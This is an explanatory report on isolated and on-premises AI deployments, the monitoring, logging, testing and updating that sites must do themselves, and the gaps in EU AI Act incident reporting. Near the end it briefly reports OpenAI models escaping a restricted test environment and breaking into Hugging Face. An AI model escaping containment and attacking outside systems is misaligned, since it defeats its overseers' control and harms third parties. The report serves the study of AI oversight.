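# Air-Gapped AI in Hospitals, Defense, Banking and Law, and the Gaps in Incident Reporting

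## What isolated AI is and why its failures stay inside one organization

Isolated AI is artificial intelligence that an organization runs without sending the model's developer any requests, answers or usage data. Most of it today consists of language models, programs that take a text request (the prompt) and return a text answer (the output). When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, both the prompt and the output pass through the chatbot company's computers, so the company holds a copy of each, at least briefly. Hospitals, defense contractors, banks and law firms run some models in isolation because law, contract or professional duty limits where they may send the patient records, weapons drawings, account details and client files they want the model to read.

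If an isolated AI model makes the same mistake in many organizations, each one sees only its own cases and cannot tell that the problem is widespread. A hospital that finds a single case will reasonably assume it was a fluke.

Responsibility for such a system falls on a provider, the organization that develops it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, the organization that uses it in its work. A bank that downloads a model, builds a search tool around it and gives the tool to staff under its own name can be both. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a model summarizes a referral letter and changes a dose of 0.5 mg to 5 mg. This is an incident if the patient takes the larger dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist spots the error first. Other sources define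 these terms differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only harm that has happened, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Laws mostly define their own, narrower categories.

### Degrees of isolation

An air-gapped system has no network connection to any outside system. To move data in or out, someone usually copies it to a USB drive or similar device and carries it across, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*. Prompts, outputs and error logs all stay with the organization. The provider knows at most which version it supplied, and perhaps not even that if the organization downloaded the model from a public site. Vendors use the term loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside the physical kind, though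 neither is an air gap in the strict sense and IBM says both are less secure.

With an on-premises system behind a firewall, the organization owns the machines, but their network connects to the internet and the firewall's rules determine what traffic may leave. Prompts and outputs normally stay inside, but this depends on details that few people check. Many software packages send telemetry (usage and error data) to their makers by default, and some document-search tools send the documents themselves to an outside service for indexing. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co, most teams that look find five to fifteen outbound connections they did not know about, though this is one engineer's impression and not a survey result. Teams can easily repeat the blog's test by blocking all outgoing traffic and seeing what breaks.

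A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. An inward-facing diode can deliver new model versions to a closed network but lets nothing back out, so outsiders see as little as they would across an air gap. The sender knows which versions it sent but not whether anyone installed them. An outward-facing one could carry error logs to an outside reader without opening a way in, but those logs may contain the material the network exists to protect.

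Classified government clouds are data centers, often run by contractors, that hold secret material for agencies. The contract determines who can see what, and two arrangements that became public in early 2026 are nearly opposite. The first came out in a lawsuit between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it runs in air-gapped classified clouds operated by defense contractors. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the government had accused it of being a potential saboteur. But the government did not rebut the evidence, and its lawyer knew of nothing to suggest that Anthropic could change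 the model without consent. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that the Anthropic executive who gave the evidence also said the company cannot see the prompts military users enter, and that any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud company.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the other arrangement, in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers (automated filters that sort content) inside the classified cloud and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI expects to verify for itself that the department respects agreed limits, which implies that it can see some of the traffic. The deployment is therefore classified but not isolated in the sense used here.

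In a private cloud tenancy, a model runs on a cloud company's machines in a space reserved for one customer. Vendors often sell this as private, but it is not air-gapped. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can use many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* describes the settings that determine who can store or receive their data. Under "none", nobody stores anything. Under "default", AWS may keep data to check for abuse, but the model's developer does not receive it. Another setting lets AWS pass prompts and outputs to the developer, and some models, including Claude Fable 5, cannot be used without it. Anthropic may keep the data from Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days. Even within one AWS account, whether a developer receives a team's prompts can therefore depend on which model the team picked.

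The loosest arrangement is a hosted service with no data retention. The prompt still goes to the provider's machines, where automated filters can scan it during processing, but the provider keeps no copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing prompts or responses at rest once the request is over. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to catch abuse, but it excludes approved customers' content from those logs. Whatever the contract, it still keeps some content, such as images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

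| Arrangement | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who can see technical errors | Who knows the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | The organization | The organization | The organization |
| On-premises behind a firewall | The organization, plus anyone its software contacts | The organization; software makers if telemetry is on | The organization; software makers if telemetry is on |
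| One-way data link, inward | The organization | The organization | The organization; the sender knows only what it sent |
| Classified government cloud | The agency; the operator or provider where the contract allows | The agency and the operator | The agency and the operator; the provider if it supplies updates |
| Private cloud tenancy | The customer; the cloud company or the provider, depending on settings and model | The customer and the cloud company | The customer and the cloud company |
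| Hosted, no data retention | The customer; the provider's filters during the request | The customer and the provider | The customer and the provider |
| Hosted, ordinary terms | The customer and the provider, often for about 30 days | The customer and the provider | The customer and the provider |

The column on errors covers failures such as crashes and timeouts, which leave a technical trace. A wrong answer leaves no such trace because it is an ordinary output, so people can recognize it only if they know or find out the right answer.

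### Why organizations run models locally

For a long time, most organizations could not choose the stricter arrangements. The weights of a model like Claude, meaning the trained numbers that determine its answers, stay with the developer unless a special contract places them elsewhere, so organizations usually have to send their data to the model. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can run where the data is already kept. A model file fits on a portable drive, at roughly 10 to 400 gigabytes by tianpan.co's figures. According to the same blog, both the open models and the software for running them are good enough for most business tasks.

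Building an air-gapped AI system also takes less skill than it used to. *Safe at Home* (Binnie, 2026) shows readers of *Linux Magazine* how to build one with the program Ollama, citing privacy and lower cost as reasons. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a larger-scale product that US agencies can buy to run NVIDIA's open models on isolated machines, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Each agency that does this has a version of the model that nobody else has, which benefits the agency but makes its failures harder to compare with those at other sites.

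Confidentiality is the main benefit, because a breach at the provider cannot expose documents that the provider never received. Isolation also keeps the model stable, so staff who test a model in March can rely on having the same one in October. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had unrebutted evidence that Claude does not "change or degrade on its own" inside a secure government system, and that Anthropic cannot alter it there unilaterally.

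Another reason to isolate AI is independence from the vendor. On September 24, 2026, OpenAI shut down its hosted Videos API, which customers' software used to generate video, and customers who had built on it had no say. A vendor cannot withdraw a model file stored on a hospital's own disk. The Department of War feared an extreme version of the same problem, in which a vendor would cut off Claude or push a harmful update during a military operation.

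But this stability also slows fixes. The provider of a hosted model can fix a defect for every customer in an afternoon. On an air-gapped network, each new version has to go through a signed release process and a new security review, as tianpan.co describes, and someone has to log its chain of custody. Sites that update on their own schedules end up running different versions, and a defect the provider has already fixed can remain at some of them for months.

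### One wrong answer, hosted and isolated

Suppose the misplaced decimal point in the earlier example reflects a general fault, and the model occasionally turns 0.5 into 5 in long letters with a certain table layout.

When a hospital sends such a letter to a hosted service on ordinary terms, the clinician who reads the summary has the first chance to notice a problem, then the pharmacist, then the patient. The hospital's IT staff might find it if they review logs. On the provider's side, Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen prompts and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic log reviews.

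None of these checks is likely to catch a wrong dose. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes its automated review as a means of flagging harmful content, and "5 mg" is not harmful content. The provider is more likely to learn of the error through its support desk. If three hospitals complain in the same month, one team reads all three complaints. It can establish which version was running, retrieve the exchanges if the logs still exist and the contract allows it, reproduce the fault and correct it for everyone. The patient or the hospital may also report the case to auditors, researchers, journalists or public incident databases.

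When the same model runs on the hospital's own closed network, the clinician, pharmacist, patient and IT staff are about as likely to notice an error as before. The provider's filters, log reviewers and support desk can no longer catch it, so the provider finds out only if someone at the hospital writes to them. If the hospital downloaded the weights, the developer may not know that the deployment exists. IT opens a ticket, someone corrects the record, clinicians get a reminder to check doses, and the ticket is closed. The next hospital using the same model doesn't learn about the error.

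An isolated site loses the provider's automated monitors, but people also report many of the incidents in AI services. As a rough indication, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The human share is probably higher for wrong answers, because production incidents include faults in running the service, which machines catch more easily than a plausible wrong answer. An isolated site still has people who can notice such errors, but it loses the place where observations from different sites are combined.

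Proposals for outside oversight of AI mostly do not extend to isolated sites. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting a model while it is in use, and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. The ratings rely on evidence from large hosting companies, and Ansari treats local and open-weight deployment as a limit on the ratings' scope.

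### The same defect at 200 sites

Suppose 200 sites each use the same model 5,000 times a month, and a defect causes harm once in every 50,000 uses. The defect would cause an average of 20 harms a month across all the sites, but a single site would see only one about every ten months.

Each site then expects 5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.1 harmful events a month. For rare events that occur independently of one another, the number at any one site very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this kind. With an average of 0.1:

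- The chance of no event is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%.
- The chance of one or more is the remainder, about 9.5%.
- The chance of exactly one is 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 9.0%, which leaves about 0.5% for two or more.

In a typical month, then, about 181 sites have no harmful events, 18 have one event, and a single site has two or more. Staff at the 181 sites have reasonable local grounds for thinking that the model works, and staff at each of the 18 have only an anecdote. Across all 200 sites, the model has run a million times and caused about 20 harmful events, roughly five a week. Anyone who could read the reports together would probably start asking questions within the first two weeks.

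Individual sites gather evidence of the defect slowly. After a year, the expected number of events per site is 1.2, so about 70% of sites have had at least one and about a third have had two or more. By then the defect has caused about 240 harms across all sites.

These results depend on three generous assumptions. The first is that the events are independent. Real defects tend to depend on the input, so a hospital that receives many letters with the troublesome table might see four cases while its neighbors see none. Such a cluster is easier to notice, but also easier to blame on local causes, such as that hospital's scanner or template.

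Every site must also run the same version. If the sites are split evenly among four versions and only one has the defect, the pooled total falls from 20 events to 5. Someone who does not know which sites run which version will divide those 5 events by the full million uses and get a rate of one in 200,000, a quarter of the true rate at the affected sites.

The weakest assumption is that staff recognize every event. If they recognize one in five and attribute the rest to human error or bad luck, the pool still receives about 4 reports a month, enough to raise suspicion before long. The chance that a single site recognizes two events in one month drops to about 0.02%, so this would happen at one of the 200 sites about once in two years.

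A pool of incident reports also needs a rule for counting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many. To find a shared defect, it seems better to count each event separately and record the model version, because a merged entry would hide how many events there were, which is what reveals the defect.

### How far hosted services differ

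Many failures in hosted services also go unreported. A provider that finds the decimal fault in its own records can fix it without publishing anything, unless a law requires disclosure. Its filters are designed to detect misuse, not mistakes. Under a no-retention contract, the provider has no stored exchanges to review, and OpenAI makes customers who choose that option responsible for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. A wrong answer that nobody complains about is nearly as likely to go unnoticed on such a service as on a closed network. Sidhu and colleagues argue more broadly that no single party can see every sign of harm, wherever the model runs.

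The gap between a no-retention provider and the developer of a downloaded model is one of degree, but it is large. A no-retention provider still knows how much customers use each model. All four of the large hosts in Ansari's evidence meter every request, and OpenAI treats usage statistics and support requests as its own system data, separate from customer content. If twenty complaints arrive, the provider can divide them by the number of uses to get a complaint rate. It can also replace the faulty version everywhere. The developer of a downloaded model cannot count uses or replace faulty copies, and it receives complaints only if a site volunteers them.

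Providers of hosted models are also trying to see more of how their models are used. Anthropic now keeps at least 30 days of data by default for its strongest models on every cloud where it offers them, with limited exceptions, because it says some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The same reasoning applies to rare errors, although the company does not make that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are both looking for ways to monitor use without holding customers' text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the company would receive a narrow safety signal but not the content behind it. Anthropic is phasing in an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

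Either design could in principle be used to report a suspected wrong dose as well as a suspected cyberattack. Someone would first have to write software that recognizes a wrong dose, which is much harder than recognizing a request for malware. An air-gapped network also has no outside connection for sending the report, so a person would have to decide to pass it on.

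## Catching and correcting failures inside an isolated network

Someone at an isolated site has to notice a failure before anyone can report it. The deployer therefore has to do all the work that a provider would otherwise share: record which model ran and what went into it, keep logs, rerun tests after changes, have experts check samples, and collect and investigate staff complaints. Few isolated sites have published how they do this. Some of the best-documented examples come from hospitals that rent cloud models but built their own monitoring, and most of their methods would also work on a closed network.

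### How failures come to light

Some of the best evidence on who notices AI failures comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI incidents that the company recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, against 13.7% of the others. The AI services had less varied monitoring, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, against 74 for the other services. Their monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%).

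For a smaller set of severe incidents, the researchers read the engineers' notes and classified the symptoms by hand. In 14.5% of these incidents, the service ran without errors but gave bad answers, or its content filter malfunctioned. The others were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments. Users often found the bad answers themselves, because many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

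The study covers one company, and 45.9% of its AI services were still in development or preview, so mature services may do better. It also counts only incidents that somebody noticed, so the share of all failures that people catch could be far lower than 38.3%.

At an isolated site with fewer monitors, people will probably report a larger share of the known incidents, even if they catch no more of them. With no monitors, people would report all the known incidents, but the site would know of fewer. Fixes may also be slower. Microsoft's engineers took longer to fix incidents that people reported, partly because monitor alerts often came with a troubleshooting guide.

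Ordinary monitoring is worst at catching wrong answers that pass every health check, which *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal AI assistant that Wu runs. In one, a web error page slipped into the model's input, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, but this took between 13 hours and 60 days.

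The count covers only Wu's system, which has one attentive owner, and leaves out failures nobody has found yet. Hospital staff will not read their model's output as closely.

### Recording what ran, and how much of it to keep

Investigators can rarely reproduce a wrong answer without knowing which model files and settings produced it. They need the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from its files that changes if any file changes. tianpan.co recommends approving specific fingerprints in advance and configuring the server to load only models that match them. But the same files can give different answers under different standing instructions or randomness settings, so the guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues also call for logging the configuration, the inputs and outputs, and a time-stamped history of every change to the model, its safeguards and the tools it can use.

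Staff can write down the version and settings at installation, or software can attach them to every answer. The written record takes almost no effort, but it only shows what people meant to install. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a configuration file and ran in an unfiltered fallback mode for five days, during which an installation record would have been wrong. Automatic recording takes more engineering, but it seems worth it wherever a wrong answer could hurt someone.

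Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, so a wrong answer may come from an outdated protocol rather than the model. To trace such errors, a site can store the passages, which duplicates confidential text, or only a document number and version, which works if the document system keeps old versions. Duke University Health System in North Carolina built and operates Scout, which answers questions about patient records with citations, though it runs on cloud-hosted models. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time someone uses a saved task, Duke logs the response, its citations and any feedback. If a defect is found later, Duke can use these records to find the staff who may have received a bad answer.

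The text of prompts and answers is the most useful thing to log, but also the hardest to justify keeping. University Hospital Bonn in Germany runs an open-weight model on its own closed servers and uses it with patient records that have not been anonymized. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital's data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days. The works council, which represents employees, approved the system on condition that the hospital collect no usage statistics for monitoring staff. These demands are reasonable, but they make errors harder to trace. The sites in the earlier example see one harm about every ten months, so a 30-day log would have lost the first case long before the second occurred. On a classified network, the logs may themselves be classified, as tianpan.co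 points out, so analysts with a lower clearance can't simply be given a copy.

One workable compromise is to delete most text quickly but copy an exchange into a restricted case file as soon as someone reports it. The site could keep records without text for longer, such as the time, fingerprint and document numbers, to track how much staff used each version. However, investigators couldn't search old conversations for cases that nobody reported. The site could instead keep the full logs with names removed, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information from such data.

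The logs also need protection from the people who run the system. Duke's security review found that the audit logs needed independent verification, so Duke now sends prompts and responses to a separate store for protected health information. Sidhu and colleagues recommend making any tampering detectable and recording who opens the logs.

Gaps in logging usually go unnoticed until an investigator looks for an exchange and finds no record of it. A site can find them earlier by picking an ordinary answer every month and trying to reconstruct how the system produced it. Wu found 67 checks that had done nothing for months because the commands they ran were empty.

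### Rerunning the same tests after every change

A fixed local test set is a collection of cases for which staff already know what a good answer looks like. They should rerun it whenever they change the model, the instructions or the document collection. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also suggests shadow running, in which a new system works alongside the existing process and staff record its answers without acting on them. A shadow run shows how the system handles current cases, but experts have to spend time judging the results. The fixed set takes less work and makes it easy to compare versions.

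Tests are much better at stopping old errors from returning than at finding new ones. In Wu's audit of 15 incidents, automated checks had prevented none of them but blocked 87% of repeats. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that Scout could in principle still write an unsupported answer when a search for evidence failed partway through. They moved the evidence check to just before the answer and added two tests, which now run before every deployment, to keep the problem from returning.

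Even a leading developer's tests miss problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about worse answers to three changes the company had made to its products. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal tests and its employees' own use of the product had caught none of the three. A hospital with a few hundred test cases should expect to miss more.

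Software can check a dose or a date in a test answer exactly, but marking summaries takes judgment. Expert marking is the most trustworthy and the slowest. A second AI model, used as a judge, can mark thousands of answers overnight, but on a closed network it also has to run locally and will often be a smaller model. tianpan.co advises measuring how well the judge agrees with a stronger cloud model before the site closes the network, and warns that producing the correct answers to mark against inside the network usually takes the longest. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that an AI judge needs periodic revalidation because it may keep applying outdated guidelines.

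How often to test is still mostly guesswork. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring general capabilities instead of testing each task. This would save a small site a lot of work, but the paper leaves test frequency and acceptable error levels to later research.

A fixed test set cannot catch drift in local data. A laboratory may start printing units in a different place, or doctors may begin prescribing a drug that was rare when the site chose its model, but the test score stays the same because the model and the test letters have not changed. Even on live data, a single score can mislead. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 through five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its output fell 6.5-fold. To detect drift, a site can keep the fixed set and add a second one that it refreshes with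 recent cases every few months. If the model scores well on the old cases and worse on the new ones, the data have probably changed. Simple counts, such as the average length of incoming letters or the share of searches that find no document, can give an earlier hint.

### Having experts check samples

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a model on drafting hospital discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. A technical monitor would probably have missed it. The clinicians found the error before clinical use, so no wrong summary entered a patient's chart.

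Experts can read only a small part of what a busy system produces. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias, and scored each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Duke requires checks on at least 5 patient cases before up to about 5 people share a saved task, and at least 30 test runs before about 20 people share it. Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

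If errors are independent and occur at rate *p*, a random sample of *n* outputs contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column uses *n* = 235, which is 4.7% of the 5,000 monthly uses in the earlier example.

| How often the error occurs | Chance that 5 outputs include one | Chance that 30 include one | Chance that 235 include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
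| 1 in 100 | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 21% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Random sampling of this kind will quickly reveal a common fault, but at the rate of the rare defect in the earlier example, a site checking 235 outputs a month would wait almost 18 years on average to sample one case, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Experts can improve the chance of finding such defects by choosing risky outputs, such as summaries that contain doses or letters in a new format. This finds more errors per hour of review but does not measure the overall error rate, so the site should keep these results separate from those of its random sample.

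Reviewers may also approve everything. *For the record* cites a finding that careful review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it warns that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to realize that something is missing. People also tend to trust automated output over contrary evidence (automation bias). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

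If a reviewer has approved 200 answers out of 200, the model may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. A site can test the reviewer by adding answers it knows are wrong to the review queue, kept apart from real patient records and client files, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Wu tests software similarly, by breaking the system on purpose to see whether each safeguard responds. A site can also give two people the same sample to review, but both may trust the model too much.

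### Reports from staff and someone to follow them up

Since experts see so little of the output, the site depends on ordinary users to notice rare errors, and most users give no feedback. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a cloud-hosted model inside the patient record system of an academic medical center, where clinicians could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. They rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Junior doctors used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses gave feedback much more readily, so a ward with many complaints may just have more nurses using it. A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, because users reject correct answers whose style or format they dislike.

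A sensible design for a one-minute report is a button that automatically attaches the exchange, the fingerprint and the document numbers, then asks the user what was wrong and whether anyone acted on it. Few people will fill in a long form, and a single click, though easy, gives an investigator little information. Duke built structured error reporting into Scout after informal channels proved too slow for sorting problems as use grew. Staff may hesitate to report errors if managers could use the reports to judge staff performance, so the site should decide whether to allow that before introducing the button.

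After a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists in Bonn, Nowak and colleagues surveyed all of them about critical errors, meaning ones that could harm a patient if nobody corrected them. Three of the 16 who had used the model to draft a report's conclusion had seen at least one. Nobody reported any for translation, simplification or email drafting. These answers rely on memory, and no independent panel checked them, but a survey also reaches people who never click a button to report an error.

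Changes in user feedback are hard to interpret. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), errors fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December after a team fixed problems users had reported. The study had only 107 feedback entries, though, and that share also falls when more users send praise. A month without reports may mean that the model worked well or that staff gave up on reporting. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that user complaints are unlikely to be enough on their own.

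Someone must also be responsible for handling reports. The IT department can read the logs but may not recognize a wrong dose, and a pharmacist who would recognize it may not be able to retrieve the exchange. A small team with both skills seems best, provided that it can suspend a use of the model without waiting for a committee. Wu's investigations identify what triggered each failure, what spread it and what hid it. Wu also recommends recording how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If the same fault keeps recurring under new ticket numbers, the team is probably treating cases one at a time.

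Most deployers can't repair a model's weights. In *AI in the Dark*, a talk about putting an AI service into production on an air-gapped defense network, Gheorghe-Roman (2026) notes that a team there also can't respond to invented answers by switching to another online model. The team can still change the instructions, correct the documents, add an automatic check or ban a task. Duke told its model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. It applied the rule first to the task where clinicians had found the problem and finally to Scout's standing instructions, which protected every user. The correction was in place by June, about two months after the discovery.

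### Bringing in updates, fixes and warnings

When a fix requires a new model from outside the air-gapped network, someone downloads the model on a connected machine, scans it and compares its fingerprint with the one the developer published. They then transfer the file on encrypted media or through a one-way link. Inside the network, staff check the fingerprint again, place the file in an internal store, run the test set and ask for approval to use the model.

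A matching fingerprint proves that nobody altered the file in transit, but the file could have been unsafe from the start. tianpan.co notes that researchers have shown how an attacker could hijack models through a file-conversion service on Hugging Face. It also finds no widely adopted method for signing a model's weights and checking the signature as the model loads, and advises sites to sign the files they approve with their own key.

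No one appears to have published timings for this process on air-gapped AI systems. Copying is unlikely to be the slow part, since even a 400-gigabyte model takes little more than an hour at 100 megabytes a second. Review and testing take longer. Duke's security and governance review of Scout ran from January to April 2026, although it covered a whole new application. tianpan.co warns teams planning monthly model updates that their security department may not approve them. Several weeks or months seems a fair guess for a new model, while a change to the instructions could be much quicker.

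A warning can reach an isolated site faster than a fix. An employee can read on a connected computer that a version of the model misreads doses in tables and carry the message inside on paper, and that same day the site can stop using the model for letters containing such tables. Getting the warning to someone who will act on it is harder. The developer of a downloaded model has no customer list, so the site has to assign someone to read the developer's notices and compare them with its inventory of model fingerprints. If the site has trained the model further, the model's fingerprint will no longer match the one in the warning, even though the defect may well remain, so the inventory should also list the original model.

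Some sites will knowingly keep a defective version, possibly for good reasons. A new version requires another round of testing and can introduce its own faults, as Anthropic's three changes did. In the earlier example, though, if a site delays the fix for six months, the expected number of harms is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is about 45%. Its managers might accept that risk, but if all 200 sites make the same choice, the delay causes about 120 harms.

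A site that keeps the old version can ban the affected task, require a manual check or accept the risk. In each case, it should record the defect, the workaround, who approved the decision and when the decision expires. Without that record, the site may lose the knowledge when an employee leaves, and staff may stop using the workaround while the defect remains.

Isolation can fail, so it needs testing. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Bonn has automated isolation tests that staff can rerun after each update. The tests try to reach public internet addresses from inside the system, compare the firewall's rules with the approved list, and check that the software shuts down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The monitor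 detected no outside connections during the week-long pilot.

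## What AI incident laws and public databases require and miss

A site that finds and corrects a failure often has no duty to tell anyone outside. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act is fairly broad, but it places the main reporting duty on the provider, who usually knows least about what happened at an isolated site. State laws in California and New York cover only the developers of the most powerful models and a few extreme kinds of event. Public databases accept almost any case, but only after someone has made it public.

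### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, exam scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. A tool that summarizes contracts or drafts emails would normally not count as high-risk.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition requires harm to have already happened, so near misses do not count.

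According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its AI system caused or probably caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after someone becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

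The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

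The Act puts the duty on the provider for much the same reason that product safety law puts it on the manufacturer. The manufacturer designed the product, hears complaints from many customers and can fix a defect for all of them. That reasoning is weaker for an isolated system, because its provider may hear no complaints.

### When the provider cannot see the system

Suppose a vendor starts selling a credit-scoring system in January 2028, after the Act's postponed duties for such systems have begun, and a bank runs it on a closed network. On March 1, bank staff realize that the system has been marking down applicants from one ethnic group. This is probably a breach of fundamental rights, so the 15-day limit applies.

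Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a bank that identifies a serious incident with an AI system it deploys must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the bank can't reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the duty passes to the bank when the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

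The vendor then has to judge whether its system caused the problem, but the bank holds the applications, scores and logs. The bank's lawyers will want to check what it may release. The reporting period may already have started, because Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the lawyers take ten days, the vendor has five of the 15 days left. It can still meet the deadline with an incomplete report, though that report may contain little beyond the bank's account.

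After reporting, the vendor must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. On a closed network, the vendor can't alter the system but the bank can. The bank's IT staff may well have changed the instructions or replaced a file on the day they found the fault. They should save a copy of the model files, settings and affected cases before they fix anything.

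None of this happens if the bank's staff do not recognize the pattern, or if they recognize it and keep quiet.

If the bank builds the system itself from an open-weight model, it may have no vendor to inform. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), a business may become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own brand on someone else's, or if it gives a general-purpose model a new intended purpose by fine-tuning or configuring it for a high-risk use. The Commission planned to publish separate guidelines in the second or third quarter of 2026 on how responsibility passes from one company to the next.

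A bank in this position has to notice the incident, decide whether its own system caused it, and report itself. If it wrongly decides that its system wasn't the cause, nobody outside the bank is likely to find out. If it does report, the report goes only to the authority, since Article 73 doesn't require the bank to tell the model's original developer or other banks that use the same weights.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but they can report only those they know about. In July 2026, OpenAI knew a good deal about the break-in at Hugging Face because the models that carried it out were running in its own test environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how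 many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to press coverage summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The developer of a downloaded model could not answer either question about isolated copies.

### The draft guidance and the exceptions for other sectors

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 on September 26, 2025. In its notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it asked for examples of how the Article 73 reporting duty overlaps with other reporting rules.

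According to a summary by Latham & Watkins, the draft counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when a clinician acts on a wrong medical analysis or a loan is refused because of a flawed AI assessment. A narrower definition would have excluded most failures of language models that advise staff, because a person usually acts on the output before anyone is harmed.

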